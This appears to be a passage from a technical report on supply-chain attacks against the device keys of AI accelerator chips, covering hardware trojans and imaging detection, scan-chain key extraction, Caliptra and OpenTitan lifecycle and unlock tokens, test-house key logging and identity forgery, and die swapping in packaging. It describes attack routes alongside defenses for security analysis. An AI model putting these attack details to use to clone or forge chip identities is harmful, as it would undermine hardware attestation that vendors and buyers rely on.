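Imaging at the higher magnification is manageable for a small part of a chip. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 images would cover an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates at the lower magnification. The higher magnification needs sixteen times as many, or 1,232. A vendor knows where its key generator is and could inspect that area first, though a foundry might instead alter the circuits that carry the random bits to the fuses.

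Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), tested how well imaging finds changes across much larger areas, using four real chips made on 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometer processes. One team left the chips untouched but altered each one's design files in ten places, so that the chip appeared to have an extra logic cell (a small standard block of transistors) in four places and the wrong cell in six. A second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope, and used software to look for the differences.

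The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells out of about 3.4 million, few enough for people to check by hand.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analyzed the same images with a different method, comparing the positions of the vias, the small metal connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. Their software found all the replaced cells, including the three the earlier team had missed, but raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometer chip because of bright spots in the images.

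| Process | Cells on the chip | Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms for replaced cells | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

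These results may overstate how well inspection works, because the first team had placed its changes at random, while a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometer library that perform different functions but have vias in the same places, so better images of the same kind would not tell them apart. Most of these pairs consist of an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the bit on unchanged.

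Inverting a random bit leaves it just as random, so these swaps wouldn't weaken a key if the foundry applied them to the random bits themselves. They could do more damage in the logic that controls a root of trust. Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in a 28-nanometer layout of Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. In simulation, the altered processor gave every program the highest level of access. On a real chip, a program with that access might be able to read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers did not manufacture the altered design and acknowledge that the change would become obvious once a program tried something it should not be allowed to do.

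A designer can avoid this problem by excluding certain types of cell. Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine from their 28-nanometer design, which removed all five matching pairs and changed the chip's area, timing and power use by less than 0.05 percent each. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The fix doesn't address dopant changes, because the study covered only attackers who swap standard cells.

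### What is known about the processes used for AI chips

Leading AI accelerators use processes that foundries call 5, 4 or 3 nanometers, and no comparable public imaging test appears to exist at that scale. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as they shrink. This is plausible, since smaller cells have more regular layouts. But the prediction is based on four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometers.

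Large chips would also take a long time to inspect. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip. At that rate, one microscope would take more than three years to photograph an 800-square-millimeter accelerator die, and its smaller features would probably need more magnification. Several microscopes could share the work, or the inspector could photograph only the root of trust.

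The closest result comes from a contest on 7-nanometer layouts, reported in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025). Four teams with 23 designers in total tried to make layouts resistant to added malicious circuits, called trojans, while three experts tried to insert them. Even highly optimized layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The contest shows that a foundry could find room for malicious logic on a modern chip. It doesn't show whether an inspector would find that logic afterwards, because it took place before manufacturing.

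A trojan can also be very small. A2, which Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and others presented in 2016, uses an analog circuit that collects a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. Once an unusual sequence of operations builds up enough charge, the circuit changes a stored bit. The chip behaves normally until the attacker triggers that sequence, which ordinary tests are unlikely to run. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues write in *A Touch of Evil* (2017) that A2 evaded known defenses, including split manufacturing, in which separate foundries make different layers of a chip. A2 targeted a processor's privileges, but the same principle could let a key generator pass its tests and produce weak keys later.

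### Better tests and outside randomness

A vendor could make the generator's self-test harder to fool by choosing new input after the chip leaves the foundry. In the study by Becker and colleagues, the attacker could match the checksum because the test always used the same input. If the vendor sent random input and compared the full output with a simulation, the bits the attacker had fixed would almost certainly cause a mismatch.

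Testing the generator with known values requires a way to feed them in, which Intel avoided for security reasons. The vendor could allow this access at wafer sort, before the chip holds any secrets, and then permanently disable it. A trojan that detects test mode or stays inactive until triggered would still pass the test.

The chip can also mix its own random bits with bits from elsewhere, for example by hashing 256 bits from its generator together with 256 bits from the vendor's HSM. Even if the foundry has reduced the chip's contribution to 4.3 billion possibilities, it can't search for the key without the HSM's bits. A test house that sees the HSM's bits can't compute the key either unless it knows how the generator was weakened, but the two companies could find the key by sharing what they know.

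Encrypting the HSM's bits may not prevent this. The chip would normally use a temporary key to receive them, and if that key comes from the weakened generator, the foundry can guess it too. Encryption therefore protects the bits only if the foundry has no record of the messages sent during provisioning, which is risky to assume if the foundry also runs wafer sort. The random bits that a buyer can burn into a Caliptra chip after delivery avoid the problem, because the factory never handles them.

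The foundry also builds the circuit that mixes the bits, and could make it ignore the outside ones. With elliptic-curve keys, the vendor can check for this. The chip picks a private number *x* and sends out the matching public key, *x*·G, where G is a publicly known point on the curve. The vendor then sends a random number *e*, which the chip adds to *x*. The new public key must be *x*·G + *e*·G, which the vendor can compute without knowing *x*. If the chip reports a different key, it did not add *e* correctly.

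### Myst: several chips instead of one

Mavroudis and colleagues use the same mathematics in Myst, a system that spreads one key over chips from different makers. Each chip picks a secret share *x<sub>i</sub>* and computes *x<sub>i</sub>*·G. The chips exchange hashes of these results, then the results. The sum of the results is the public key. The private key is the sum of the secret shares, but no chip ever holds all of them. The hashes commit each chip to its share before it sees the other results, so a compromised chip can't choose its share to produce a particular public key.

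The private key stays secret as long as one chip in the group is honest, even if nobody knows which one. Mavroudis and colleagues express the chance that a group is secure as 1 − *p<sup>k</sup>*, where *k* is the number of foundries and *p* is the chance that a chip from any one of them is bad. With three foundries and a 10 percent chance for each, the group has a 99.9 percent chance of being secure. The formula assumes the chances are independent. If all three suppliers buy their silicon from the same foundry, the group's chance of being secure may be no higher than 90 percent.

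The team built a prototype with 120 tamper-resistant chips that could generate keys, decrypt messages and sign data. The design suits the HSM that holds a vendor's signing key, because a vendor needs relatively few such machines and can afford extra chips in each. It would protect the key even if a foundry had weakened or compromised some of the chips.

Myst is less suitable for the device key in an accelerator. To avoid relying on one foundry, the vendor would have to put shares of the key in several chips on the board, made by different companies. The identity would then depend partly on these smaller chips, which someone could remove and attach to other hardware.

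## What test ports expose during wafer sort and final test

Even if the foundry builds the key generator honestly, the companies that test the chip may be able to read the key it produces. They need access to the inside of the chip to find defects, and during part of wafer sort and final test they have access that no customer should have.

### Scan chains and JTAG

An accelerator has billions of transistors but far fewer external contacts, so a defect deep in the circuit may not show up in the chip's ordinary output. Designers therefore link the chip's registers, the small memory cells that hold its working data, into long strings called scan chains. In test mode, the tester shifts a pattern of bits into a chain, lets the chip run for a clock cycle, then shifts the result out and compares it with the correct one. A chain of 10,000 one-bit registers takes a fifth of a millisecond to read at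 50 million bits a second. If some of those registers hold a device key, the output includes the key.

JTAG is the standard port for testing and debugging chips. The Joint Test Action Group, an industry group, developed it in the 1980s to check connections on circuit boards. Engineers now also use it to stop a processor, read its memory and load programs. A large chip can have one JTAG controller for the whole chip and others for particular blocks, so a vendor can open some and keep the rest closed.

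### A cipher key recovered through a scan chain

In 2004, Bo Yang, Kaijie Wu and Ramesh Karri published the first scan attack on a cipher chip. They attacked a circuit for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which scrambles data in 16 rounds. The final output reveals very little about the key, but the data in the registers after one round depends on the key in a much simpler way.

The attacker runs the circuit normally for a short time, then switches to test mode and shifts out the register contents through the scan chain. Comparing runs whose inputs differ in a single bit shows which bit in the chain belongs to which register. After that, three more chosen inputs are enough to work out the key. Keeping the key register out of the scan chain doesn't prevent this, because the attacker calculates the key from other registers.

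The attack depends on switching to test mode while the working data is still on the chip. According to the Open Compute Project, Caliptra flushes its stored keys and the intermediate results of its cryptographic circuits when scan mode is turned on.

### The disputed finding in an Actel chip

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported finding a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable Actel chip with military uses. They analyzed the chip's electrical emissions to extract a secret key that opened undocumented JTAG functions. They wrote that an attacker with that key could read the chip's configuration and replace its security keys.

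Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing any feature that bypassed the user's security. It said the functions were an internal test facility for factory testing and failure analysis, and that it disabled this facility in every chip it shipped. It also said that once a customer had programmed a chip, the test mode would open only with the customer's passcode.

The two sides disagreed about what the functions were for and how well they were locked. But both described factory test access that remained in the silicon after sale, so its protection depended on a lock.

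### The states of a Caliptra chip

Newer designs close test access in stages. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes a lifecycle controller, a circuit reused from OpenTitan. The controller records the chip's state in fuses, so the state survives a restart and can only move forward. The following table draws on the specification and CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide.

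| State | Purpose | What debug ports can reach | What scan chains can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip from the foundry | The lifecycle controller | Nothing |
| Test unlocked, eight stages | Testing for defects and writing unlock tokens | The whole chip, including Caliptra's core | The whole chip |
| Test locked, eight stages | Protecting chips in transit | The lifecycle controller | Nothing |
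| Manufacturing | Writing secrets and requesting a certificate | The lifecycle controller and, if the vendor allows it, a chip-level port | Nothing |
| Manufacturing with debugging unlocked | Finding faults on the line | Also Caliptra's core and the processor that runs the vendor's firmware | Areas outside Caliptra, if the vendor allows it |
| Production | Normal use | The lifecycle controller | Nothing |
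| Production with debugging unlocked | Finding faults with the vendor's authorization | As in manufacturing with debugging unlocked | Areas outside Caliptra, if the vendor allows it |
| Production end | Normal use, with no later return for analysis | The lifecycle controller, unless the vendor authorizes debugging | Nothing, unless the vendor authorizes debugging |
| Return for analysis | Finding out why a chip failed | The whole chip | The whole chip |
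| Scrap | End of life | The lifecycle controller | Nothing |

The locked test states let a vendor lock a chip after wafer sort, ship it to another company and unlock it for final test. A chip stolen in transit is as unresponsive as a blank one.

### Why the order of events matters

Test ports should be able to expose a device key only if the chip creates it before they close for good.

Suppose a vendor provisions its chips with device keys at wafer sort, then repeats the scan tests at final test to find dies that packaging has damaged. If a chip loads its key when it starts up for those tests, the final test house may be able to shift the key out, even though it took no part in provisioning. Finishing all the scan tests before the key exists prevents both the final test house and the company that runs wafer sort from getting it this way.

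Caliptra enforces the safer order, in which test access closes before the device secret is generated. Its ROM code generates the secret only after checking that the chip is in the manufacturing state, and a chip in that state can't return to the test-unlocked states. A vendor that wants full scan tests after packaging therefore has to wait until final test to generate the secret. Similarly, an OpenTitan chip doesn't produce the message that authenticates it to the provisioning appliance until it has left the test states. Public accounts of Nvidia's H100 don't cover whether scan access has closed when the key is created.

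Scan access to a blank chip also carries some risk. The chip has no secret of its own yet, but it may contain secrets that every chip of its design shares. In Caliptra, these include the obfuscation key and probably the HMAC key that protects certificate requests.

Caliptra's developers keep the registers for both keys out of the scan chains. The vendor has to do the same when it adds scan chains to the finished layout, so it needs another way to find defects in those registers.

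### What protects the secret in the manufacturing state

In CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide, the tester writes the device secret into the fuses in the manufacturing state, where "debug access is once again opened". That access is much narrower than in the test-unlocked states, although the sequence resembles the unsafe order just described.

At this stage, scan access stays off, as does debug access to Caliptra's core, which holds the device key. CHIPS Alliance explains that the core stays in a non-debug mode to stop anyone from reading secrets through the debug interfaces. Only the core can write the device secret to the fuses. The chip-level port is open, but it should lead only to registers that the vendor considers safe to expose.

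To debug the core, a tester has to set a particular pin before the chip starts and then supply a token. The hardware erases the device secret from its registers as soon as it detects that the pin is set, before it checks the token. The fuses still hold the secret, but the hardware blanks its working copies of the secret fuses while debugging is open. A tester who knows the token can therefore access the core only after the secret has been removed from it.

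These protections depend partly on the vendor's own design work. When the chip generates its secret number, the core sends it to the fuse controller over internal connections that each vendor designs for itself. If a vendor made that traffic visible through the chip-level port, the tester might see the number, but would still need the obfuscation key from the foundry to compute the device key.

The manufacturing state also requires some trust in the factory. The chip hashes the debug token it receives and compares the result with a value in the fuses, so anyone who learns the token can reuse it. CHIPS Alliance chose this simple check because a chip in this state is in "an authorized entity's facility".

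The check in production is stricter. The chip sends its identifier and a new random number, and the debugger must return both with two valid signatures, one meant to resist quantum computers. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it on that chip or another.

A tester might also leave a chip in the manufacturing state and ship it with the chip-level port open. The buyer can detect this because Caliptra includes the chip's state in its attestation. The Open Compute Project requires the certificate for the chip's first firmware to flag a chip in the manufacturing state as "not secure" and one with open debug access as "debug". The state also affects the key in that certificate, so a chip can't use the same attestation key before and after someone opens debug access. But a thief who had already copied the device secret could compute the keys of a properly locked chip and avoid both flags.

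### Unlock tokens

To move between many of these states, a chip must receive the right unlock token, a secret number that works like a password. Caliptra's reference design stores eleven 128-bit tokens in fuses. Seven reopen the chip for further tests, and the others move it to manufacturing, production, production end or return for analysis. The tester writes all eleven in the first test-unlocked state, after which software can no longer read them.

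The company that does the first wafer sort may handle every token the chips will later need, including the one that unlocks chips returned by customers. Hashing can limit what that company learns. Caliptra's fuses hold only a hash of the manufacturing debug token, so a vendor can give the company the hash and keep the token. If the vendor did the same with the token for returned chips, the company could write the hash into the fuses without being able to unlock the chips years later.

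The token that first unlocks a blank chip can't come from the fuses, because nobody has written to them yet. Caliptra instead uses the same token for every chip of a design. CHIPS Alliance requires each vendor to choose its own token and to store only a hash of it in the circuit. The foundry can read the hash in the layout, but can't recover the token from it if the token is properly random. But the company that permanently unlocks the dies at wafer sort needs the token itself.

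The chip also has a temporary unlock for early fuse tests, which ends when the chip restarts. This unlock uses the hash, so a foundry that knows the layout may not need the token to open a blank die this way.

A leaked first token exposes no device key, because a blank chip has none, but it could help a foundry that had made extra dies. The foundry could unlock them and take them through provisioning. Their certificate requests would pass the HMAC check because the circuit is genuine, but a tight quota at the signer could still stop the foundry.

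A leaked token that opened finished chips would be more damaging. MITRE's *CWE-1297*, an entry in a public catalog of hardware and software weaknesses, covers chips whose confidential information is exposed to the OSAT. Three Intel employees submitted it in 2020. In its hypothetical example, the memory of a preproduction chip contains a key that unlocks every chip of its generation, and the OSAT accidentally leaks the key. Another entry, *CWE-1273*, covers the sharing of unlock credentials.

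CWE-1297 puts less weight on dishonest staff than the arguments about collusion do. An OSAT works for many chip makers, so it might send one customer's information to another by mistake, and outsiders might break into its computers. Nondisclosure agreements are the usual safeguard, but MITRE advises chip makers to reduce what the OSAT could leak by erasing secrets from the chip's memory before handing it over, securing their communications with the OSAT, and making sure that an unlock request opens only one chip, not the whole product line. MITRE rates these measures as moderately effective.

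Vendors can follow the advice to use different tokens for each chip when the tokens are stored in Caliptra or OpenTitan fuses. OpenTitan doesn't require this, but it does require manufacturers to document how they use the tokens and when they change them. The advice can't apply to Caliptra's first token, because a blank die has no individual data that could make its token unique. Erasing memory helps only with secrets left over from an earlier stage, not with those the OSAT itself has to write.

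### Chips returned for failure analysis

When a customer returns a faulty chip, the vendor may need the same deep access as during wafer sort to find the cause. Chip makers call the state that allows this access RMA, after the "return merchandise authorization" that a customer gets before sending a product back. A Caliptra chip in production enters RMA only if someone activates a dedicated pin and supplies the RMA token. The core then clears its registers of the device secret and any random bits the buyer added, and the debug ports and scan chains open. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a similar step, in which the hardware erases the owner's code and data from flash memory before the chip can enter RMA.

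Clearing a register does not erase the fuses that supply its value. The Open Compute Project warns that the buyer's random bits don't protect against someone who obtains a chip's fuse data during a return (RMA). Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the package or remove layers of the chip, although failure analysts routinely do both. A lab that handles returns might therefore recover secrets that a test house could not reach through the ports.

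The lab could copy only the identities of the chips it received, which would be up to 1,000 if 1 percent of 100,000 accelerators came back. A Caliptra chip that has entered the RMA state can't return to production, so the vendor could revoke its certificate without inconveniencing a customer. The vendor would have to do this before the chip reached the lab, or a copied key would work until the revocation.

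A vendor can also move chips to the production-end state before selling them, which permanently rules out RMA. When investigating a failure, the vendor then has only the debug access it can authorize by signature, which might not be enough to find a manufacturing defect in a very expensive chip.

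## What test programs, fuse writers and enrollment records let a test house do

Even if a test house can't read a device key through the test ports, it still runs the equipment that provisions the chip. Its machines send public keys to the signer and issue the commands that write the fuses, and its staff decide which dies to throw away.

### How a test program writes fuses

A test program is software for automated test equipment, which powers a die or a packaged chip and measures its response. It contains the input patterns, voltages and pass limits for thousands of measurements. The chip vendor's engineers usually write it, and engineers at the test house adapt it to their machines.

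The same program can also provision the chip. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, a design-software company, explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* that the program does this after the chip passes its tests, since there is no point in giving a bad chip an identity.

The tester sends the chip commands or a small program, and a controller on the chip burns the fuses. In one OpenTitan test plan, the tester loads a program into the chip's flash memory, the program writes the settings for that version of the product, and the chip later reports the result to the tester.

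A fuse starts as 0 and can only change to 1. Until a group of fuses is locked, someone may be able to burn the remaining zeros in a key, leaving all ones, which anyone can guess. OpenTitan locks a group by storing a checksum of its contents. According to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, the lock takes effect only at the next restart, but if the contents were changed before then, they would no longer match the checksum.

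Fuses that hold no secrets also need protection. In OpenTitan's working software, the tester uses the JTAG port to load a program that writes the secure boot root keys, the public keys that the chip later uses to check its firmware. An operator who could add his own key might be able to sign software that reveals the chip's secrets. The vendor can look for added keys by reading these fuses on a sample of finished chips.

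### Who can change a test program

Engineers at both the vendor and the test house change test programs during production, for example to stop a faulty test from rejecting good chips. The tester's manufacturer supplies and updates the software these programs run on.

An altered test program might not look unusual, because ordinary programs already treat some dies differently. The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap (2023), an industry planning document, describes programs that add or remove tests for a die, or collect extra data from it, depending on its earlier results.

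Companies control versions of test programs much as other software developers do. yieldWerx's *Test Program/Recipe Management* advertises a system that separates engineering releases from production releases, sends approved programs to OSATs and uses checksums to prevent unauthorized changes. *Git and IG-Link*, from the tester maker Teradyne, recommends keeping programs as text files because compiled files make it hard to see what changed between versions. Texas Instruments replaced manual checks with twelve automatic rules that check the lot, quantity, recipe and tool after testing, according to *SMART FACTORY OPTION POST TEST SYSTEM BASED PROCESS CONTROL SPC SOLUTIONS* (2025).

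These controls work well against mistakes but are weaker against a dishonest test house, which may run the computer that calculates the checksum and could make it report the expected value. A signature that the chip itself checks, as in OpenTitan's personalization software, is harder to evade.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes stricter measures for a "guarantee processor", a security chip that would enforce international agreements on AI hardware. Factory staff would undergo background checks, and chips would be assigned to test facilities at random. An attacker who had tampered with certain batches would also have to rig the assignment to send them to a facility he controlled. Random assignment requires several test houses able to do the same work.

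### Logging injected keys

When outside equipment generates device keys and sends them through the tester unencrypted, the test program can save a copy of each one. A hundred thousand 256-bit keys take up 3.2 megabytes, which would be easy to hide in ordinary test data. The test house could then clone the identity of every chip whose key it logged. Generating the keys on the chip or injecting them in encrypted form prevents this.

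The chip-security company Rambus claims that keys "are provisioned in the open without encryption" on equipment run by contract manufacturers. The claim appears on an undated page about chips for mobile devices, and Rambus sells a product that solves the problem.

Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source project that supplies reference firmware for Arm's chip designs, provides some independent evidence. A tester sends the root of trust a bundle of keys and code. The designers intended to encrypt and sign the bundle with a key built into the circuit, but the project's *RSE provisioning* (copyright 2024) warns that the contents are currently not encrypted because a driver lacks the necessary function.

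The bundle contains the code that the chip runs to generate its unique hardware key, but not the key itself. The missing function is authenticated encryption, which normally hides the contents and detects tampering. Without it, a dishonest tester might be able to substitute code that uses a number he already knows. A chip maker could add the protection before production, so this evidence shows a gap in the reference software, not in any particular factory.

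Rambus's claim is also too broad if it means that all contractors work this way. NXP's *User Guide* describes a smart card that serves as an HSM for provisioning one of its microcontrollers in untrusted factories. None of this shows how AI accelerators receive their keys.

### Writing one secret into several chips

An operator can also inject the same secret into two chips, which gives the second a cloned identity. If the vendor prepared a key and certificate for each chip in advance, the key meant for the second chip goes unused. An operator who can read that key has a forged identity as well.

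Encryption doesn't necessarily prevent this. If every chip can decrypt the same package, the operator can send it to two chips without knowing what it contains. OpenTitan avoids this because only one chip can decrypt each package. The project also tells manufacturers to include a counter in the message.

*Automotive HSMs* (2026), a survey of security modules for cars, lists anti-replay protection and traceability as provisioning requirements meant to prevent overproduction and key cloning. If the chip generates its own key, the operator has no injected key to reuse on a second chip.

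### Adding invented keys to an enrollment batch

An operator who can add invented public keys to a batch before it reaches the signer can forge chip identities, unless the signer accepts only requests that a chip has authenticated.

A signer can also accept each chip identifier only once, and only if it is on a list made at wafer sort. OpenTitan's provisioning plan allows for such a list. An appliance can collect the identifiers at wafer sort and send them, encrypted, to a cloud service, which passes identifiers to the appliance at final test.

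The operator then needs the identifier of a real die. Taking one from a chip about to ship would leave that chip without a certificate, so a die that will never be sold is a better source. A company that runs both wafer sort and final test could instead add invented identifiers to the original list. Reconciliation, which compares certificates with chips made, shipped and scrapped, is a further check.

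In the Semiconductor Engineering article, Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions describes another defense. The foundry would issue a certificate for each wafer or die, and the packaging and test company would issue one that refers back to it. A test house that issued a certificate for a nonexistent chip would have no foundry certificate to refer to. The industry has not agreed on a common system for this, and one specialist put the cost of connecting a factory to a shared ledger at $100,000 or more.

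In the same article, Aftkhar Aslam, the chief executive of yieldWerx, calls test equipment the natural "root of trust" for certificates because it checks every die electrically. That is a good reason to use its measurements as evidence, but letting the test house sign certificates would give more power to the company best placed to create an identity for a chip that doesn't exist.

### Reusing the identities of scrapped dies

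Harrison recommends provisioning only good chips, but a chip that is good when it receives its identity can be rejected later. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne told Semiconductor Engineering that analysis after testing can change a pass to a fail. In "good die, bad neighborhood", one of the methods the Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap lists, a manufacturer rejects a die that passed, and that may work perfectly, because too many of the dies around it failed.

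The numbers could be large. A thousand wafers with 60 dies each yield 60,000 dies, and if the vendor rejects 2 percent after provisioning, 1,200 identities belong to scrap. What a test house can do with them depends on what it has kept:

- With a logged device key, it can clone the scrapped die's identity in software. The original will never report from somewhere else and expose the copy.
- With the die itself, it can attach a genuine identity to other hardware, provided the root of trust still works. A die with broken computing circuits may be good enough.
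- With only an unused identifier, it can submit a new key under that number and obtain a forged identity, unless the signer authenticates requests.

Signing certificates after the final decision on each die removes much of this risk. Basoco says that certificate generation and final sorting both take place after testing, away from the tester. The vendor must still revoke the certificates of dies that fail later, for example after packaging.

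Caliptra also has a scrap state that a chip can enter from any other state without a token. According to CHIPS Alliance, the chip then erases all the secrets in its fuses. This protects against someone who later finds the discarded die, but the test house usually has to give the command, and a die too damaged to run can't carry it out. Erasing the fuses also doesn't protect a key that someone has already copied.

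### What enrollment records contain

For a key stored in fuses, the enrollment record needs only the chip's identifier, its public key and usually its certificate. A vendor that injects keys may also have a copy of the device key. OpenTitan's provisioning appliance sends each new certificate to a registry, and buyers can import it from there. A forger who tricks the appliance into signing a certificate may therefore also get it registered, in which case a buyer who checks the registry will find it there.

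The records a vendor keeps for a PUF depend on how the chip uses it. If the chip derives a key pair from its PUF, the vendor can store the public key just as it would for a fused key. The error-correction data, often called helper data, may be stored with the public key or on the chip.

Other systems use stored PUF responses instead of a key pair. As *DUFT* (2026) explains, the manufacturer sends the PUF a series of inputs, called challenges, and stores the responses. To authenticate the chip later, the verifier repeats a stored challenge and compares the new response with the stored one. Unlike a public key, the stored responses have to stay secret, but the test house may see them all during enrollment.

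Someone who steals the database can answer its challenges without the chip. With enough challenge-response pairs, he may also be able to train a model that predicts responses to new challenges, according to *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017). Each model imitates only one chip, so he would need a separate set of pairs for every identity.

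| What the record contains | What a thief can do | What someone who alters it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, public key and certificate, for a fused or PUF-derived key | Learn which chips exist, but not clone them | Make a forged identity look like a recorded chip, or hide a revocation, but not sign a certificate |
| The same, plus a copy of the device key | Clone every chip in the database | Substitute a key of his own if the verifier relies on the database instead of a certificate |
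| PUF challenges and responses | Imitate the listed chips in software | Add responses for a chip that doesn't exist, which has the same effect as a forged identity |

Encrypting the records limits the damage from theft. *PUF-RLA* (2020) encrypts its entries and shuffles the challenges and responses before storing them. In the protocol in *Remote quantum-safe authentication of entities with physical unclonable functions* (2021), the verifier deletes each entry after use, so a recorded answer can't be reused. It doesn't protect against insiders with access to the whole database, though. Neither encryption nor deletion helps if the test house kept its own copy of the original readings.

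CITADEL's cloud database would be a more valuable target. Raj and colleagues store chip identifiers, cryptographic keys, the keys that unlock obfuscated designs and each chip's authorization status there. Someone able to change that status might make a scrapped chip appear fit for sale.

### Intrusions at foundries and equipment makers

On August 3, 2018, a virus spread through computers and production tools at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC (2018) blamed a mistake in installing software for a new tool, and said the tool then infected the company's network. Liberty Times reported that the virus was a variant of the WannaCry ransomware, that staff had connected the tool without first scanning it in isolation, and that TSMC lost about $170 million in revenue. TSMC said the virus had not compromised confidential information or data integrity.

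Malicious code could reach provisioning the same way the virus reached TSMC, because a test house also has to install equipment and software from outside suppliers. Such code could alter a test program without stopping production, though there is no indication that that virus did this.

Data I/O, an American company hit by ransomware in August 2025, is closer to provisioning. It makes machines that program chips and load their security data, and SecurityWeek's *Chip Programming Firm Data I/O Hit by Ransomware* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Foxconn among its customers. The attack disrupted production and shipping. Data I/O (2025) said the attackers got in through a flaw in another company's firewall service and had not targeted it specifically. It believed it had no remaining "risk exposure", which doesn't specifically rule out the theft of customers' keys or programming files.

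Advantest, which makes testers for AI processors and other chips, detected a ransomware attack on February 15, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (2026). The company said in preliminary findings, quoted in The Record's *Leading Japanese semiconductor supplier responding to ransomware attack*, that an outsider may have accessed parts of its network. TechRadar's *Major Japanese semiconductor supplier hit by ransomware attack* reports that it was not yet clear whether the attacker had stolen customer data, and mentions earlier attacks on Microchip and Applied Materials. These early accounts don't report any change to tester software or any effect on provisioning at Advantest's customers.

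Employees with legitimate access have also taken valuable files out of chip companies. In 2020, the Taiwanese foundry UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to trade secret theft, after engineers it had hired from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary brought confidential memory-chip files with them. That case involved designs rather than device keys.

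## Whether a die can be swapped or altered during packaging

A company that packages accelerators could combine dies that don't belong together, or change the wiring between them. If it packaged the die holding the device key with the wrong silicon, a genuine key would authenticate hardware it wasn't meant for.

### How the parts fit together

Leading AI accelerators use 2.5D packaging, which places compute dies and stacks of memory side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slab whose fine wires connect them. Solder balls called microbumps join the dies to the interposer. Vertical metal connections run through the interposer to larger bumps underneath, which lead to the package substrate and the board. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) models such a package with microbumps 20 to 40 micrometers apart and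 an interposer 50 to 100 micrometers thick, about as thick as a sheet of paper.

TSMC itself usually attaches Nvidia's dies and memory to the interposer, and OSATs often do later steps, such as attaching the interposer to the substrate. Swapping a die would give TSMC little that it couldn't achieve by altering the dies it makes. An OSAT doesn't control the circuits, so a swap would give it a new way to cheat, but only if it receives the dies loose, because a die is hard to remove from the interposer without damage.

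Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) write in *2.5D Root of Trust* that nearly all the chiplets (dies designed to share a package) in today's 2.5D systems come from one designer and one manufacturer. They expect designers to start combining chiplets from several vendors, some of them untrusted.

### Where the device key is

Nvidia's H100 has one compute die, with memory stacks beside it. Gu and colleagues report that only a processor inside the GPU can read the fused device key, so the key is almost certainly in the compute die. If a packaging house replaces that die with another H100 die, the package takes on the new die's identity. Replacing the memory leaves the identity unchanged. The vendor can detect a die swap at final test if it recorded which die was meant for which package.

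Slides from AMD (2024) show that the MI300A has four I/O dies on a passive interposer, which has wires but no transistors. Six GPU dies and three CPU dies sit on top of the I/O dies, which also connect to eight memory stacks. The layout doesn't show which die holds the device key. If it is an I/O die, a package with swapped compute dies could still present a genuine identity.

A packaging house might package GPU dies that failed at wafer sort with I/O dies that hold keys, and divert the good GPU dies. The resulting packages could help make a declared data center look full. The diverted dies would still need other I/O dies and memory to do any work, so the vendor could limit this fraud by counting I/O dies as carefully as GPU dies.

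Some designs store the key on a separate die from the compute logic. In *COMA* (Azar, Farahmand and colleagues, 2019), a trusted foundry makes a security die in an older process, and an untrusted foundry makes the faster accelerator die in the same package. All messages to and from the accelerator pass through the security die, which also sends it an unlocking key at each activation. The accelerator die has a PUF, and the security die stores a key derived from it. The security die could detect a replacement accelerator if it refused any key other than the one it first stored.

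Nvidia's B200 has two compute dies. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used ordinary software to measure memory access times across the GPU. They found two groups of 74 processing units and a delay of 30 clock cycles (15.5 nanoseconds) for crossing between the dies. The measurements don't show where the device key is. If the certificate covers a key in only one die, a packaging house could replace the other die without affecting the chip's identity.

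A vendor could prevent this by making the identity depend on both dies. Each die would pick a secret number, *a* or *b*, and the certificate would contain the public key *a*·G + *b*·G, as in Myst. Replacing either die would change the sum, so the package would no longer match its certificate. A simpler option is to certify each die separately, record which dies belong together, and require both to sign the verifier's random number.

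Either method can reveal a swap during packaging only if the dies have identities before they reach the packaging house. If the dies first create their keys at final test, the certificate will cover whatever dies are in the package. Creating the keys at wafer sort lets the vendor check at final test that the package contains the right dies, but it also means the packaging house handles dies that already hold keys.

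### Which parts are worth replacing

A forger is unlikely to counterfeit a compute die. A high-end die can measure 800 square millimeters and contain tens of billions of transistors. To make a working substitute, the forger would need a comparable design, a set of masks, and production at one of the few foundries capable of it. The forger could probably earn more by selling the dies openly. A substitute that didn't work would fail final test at an honest test house.

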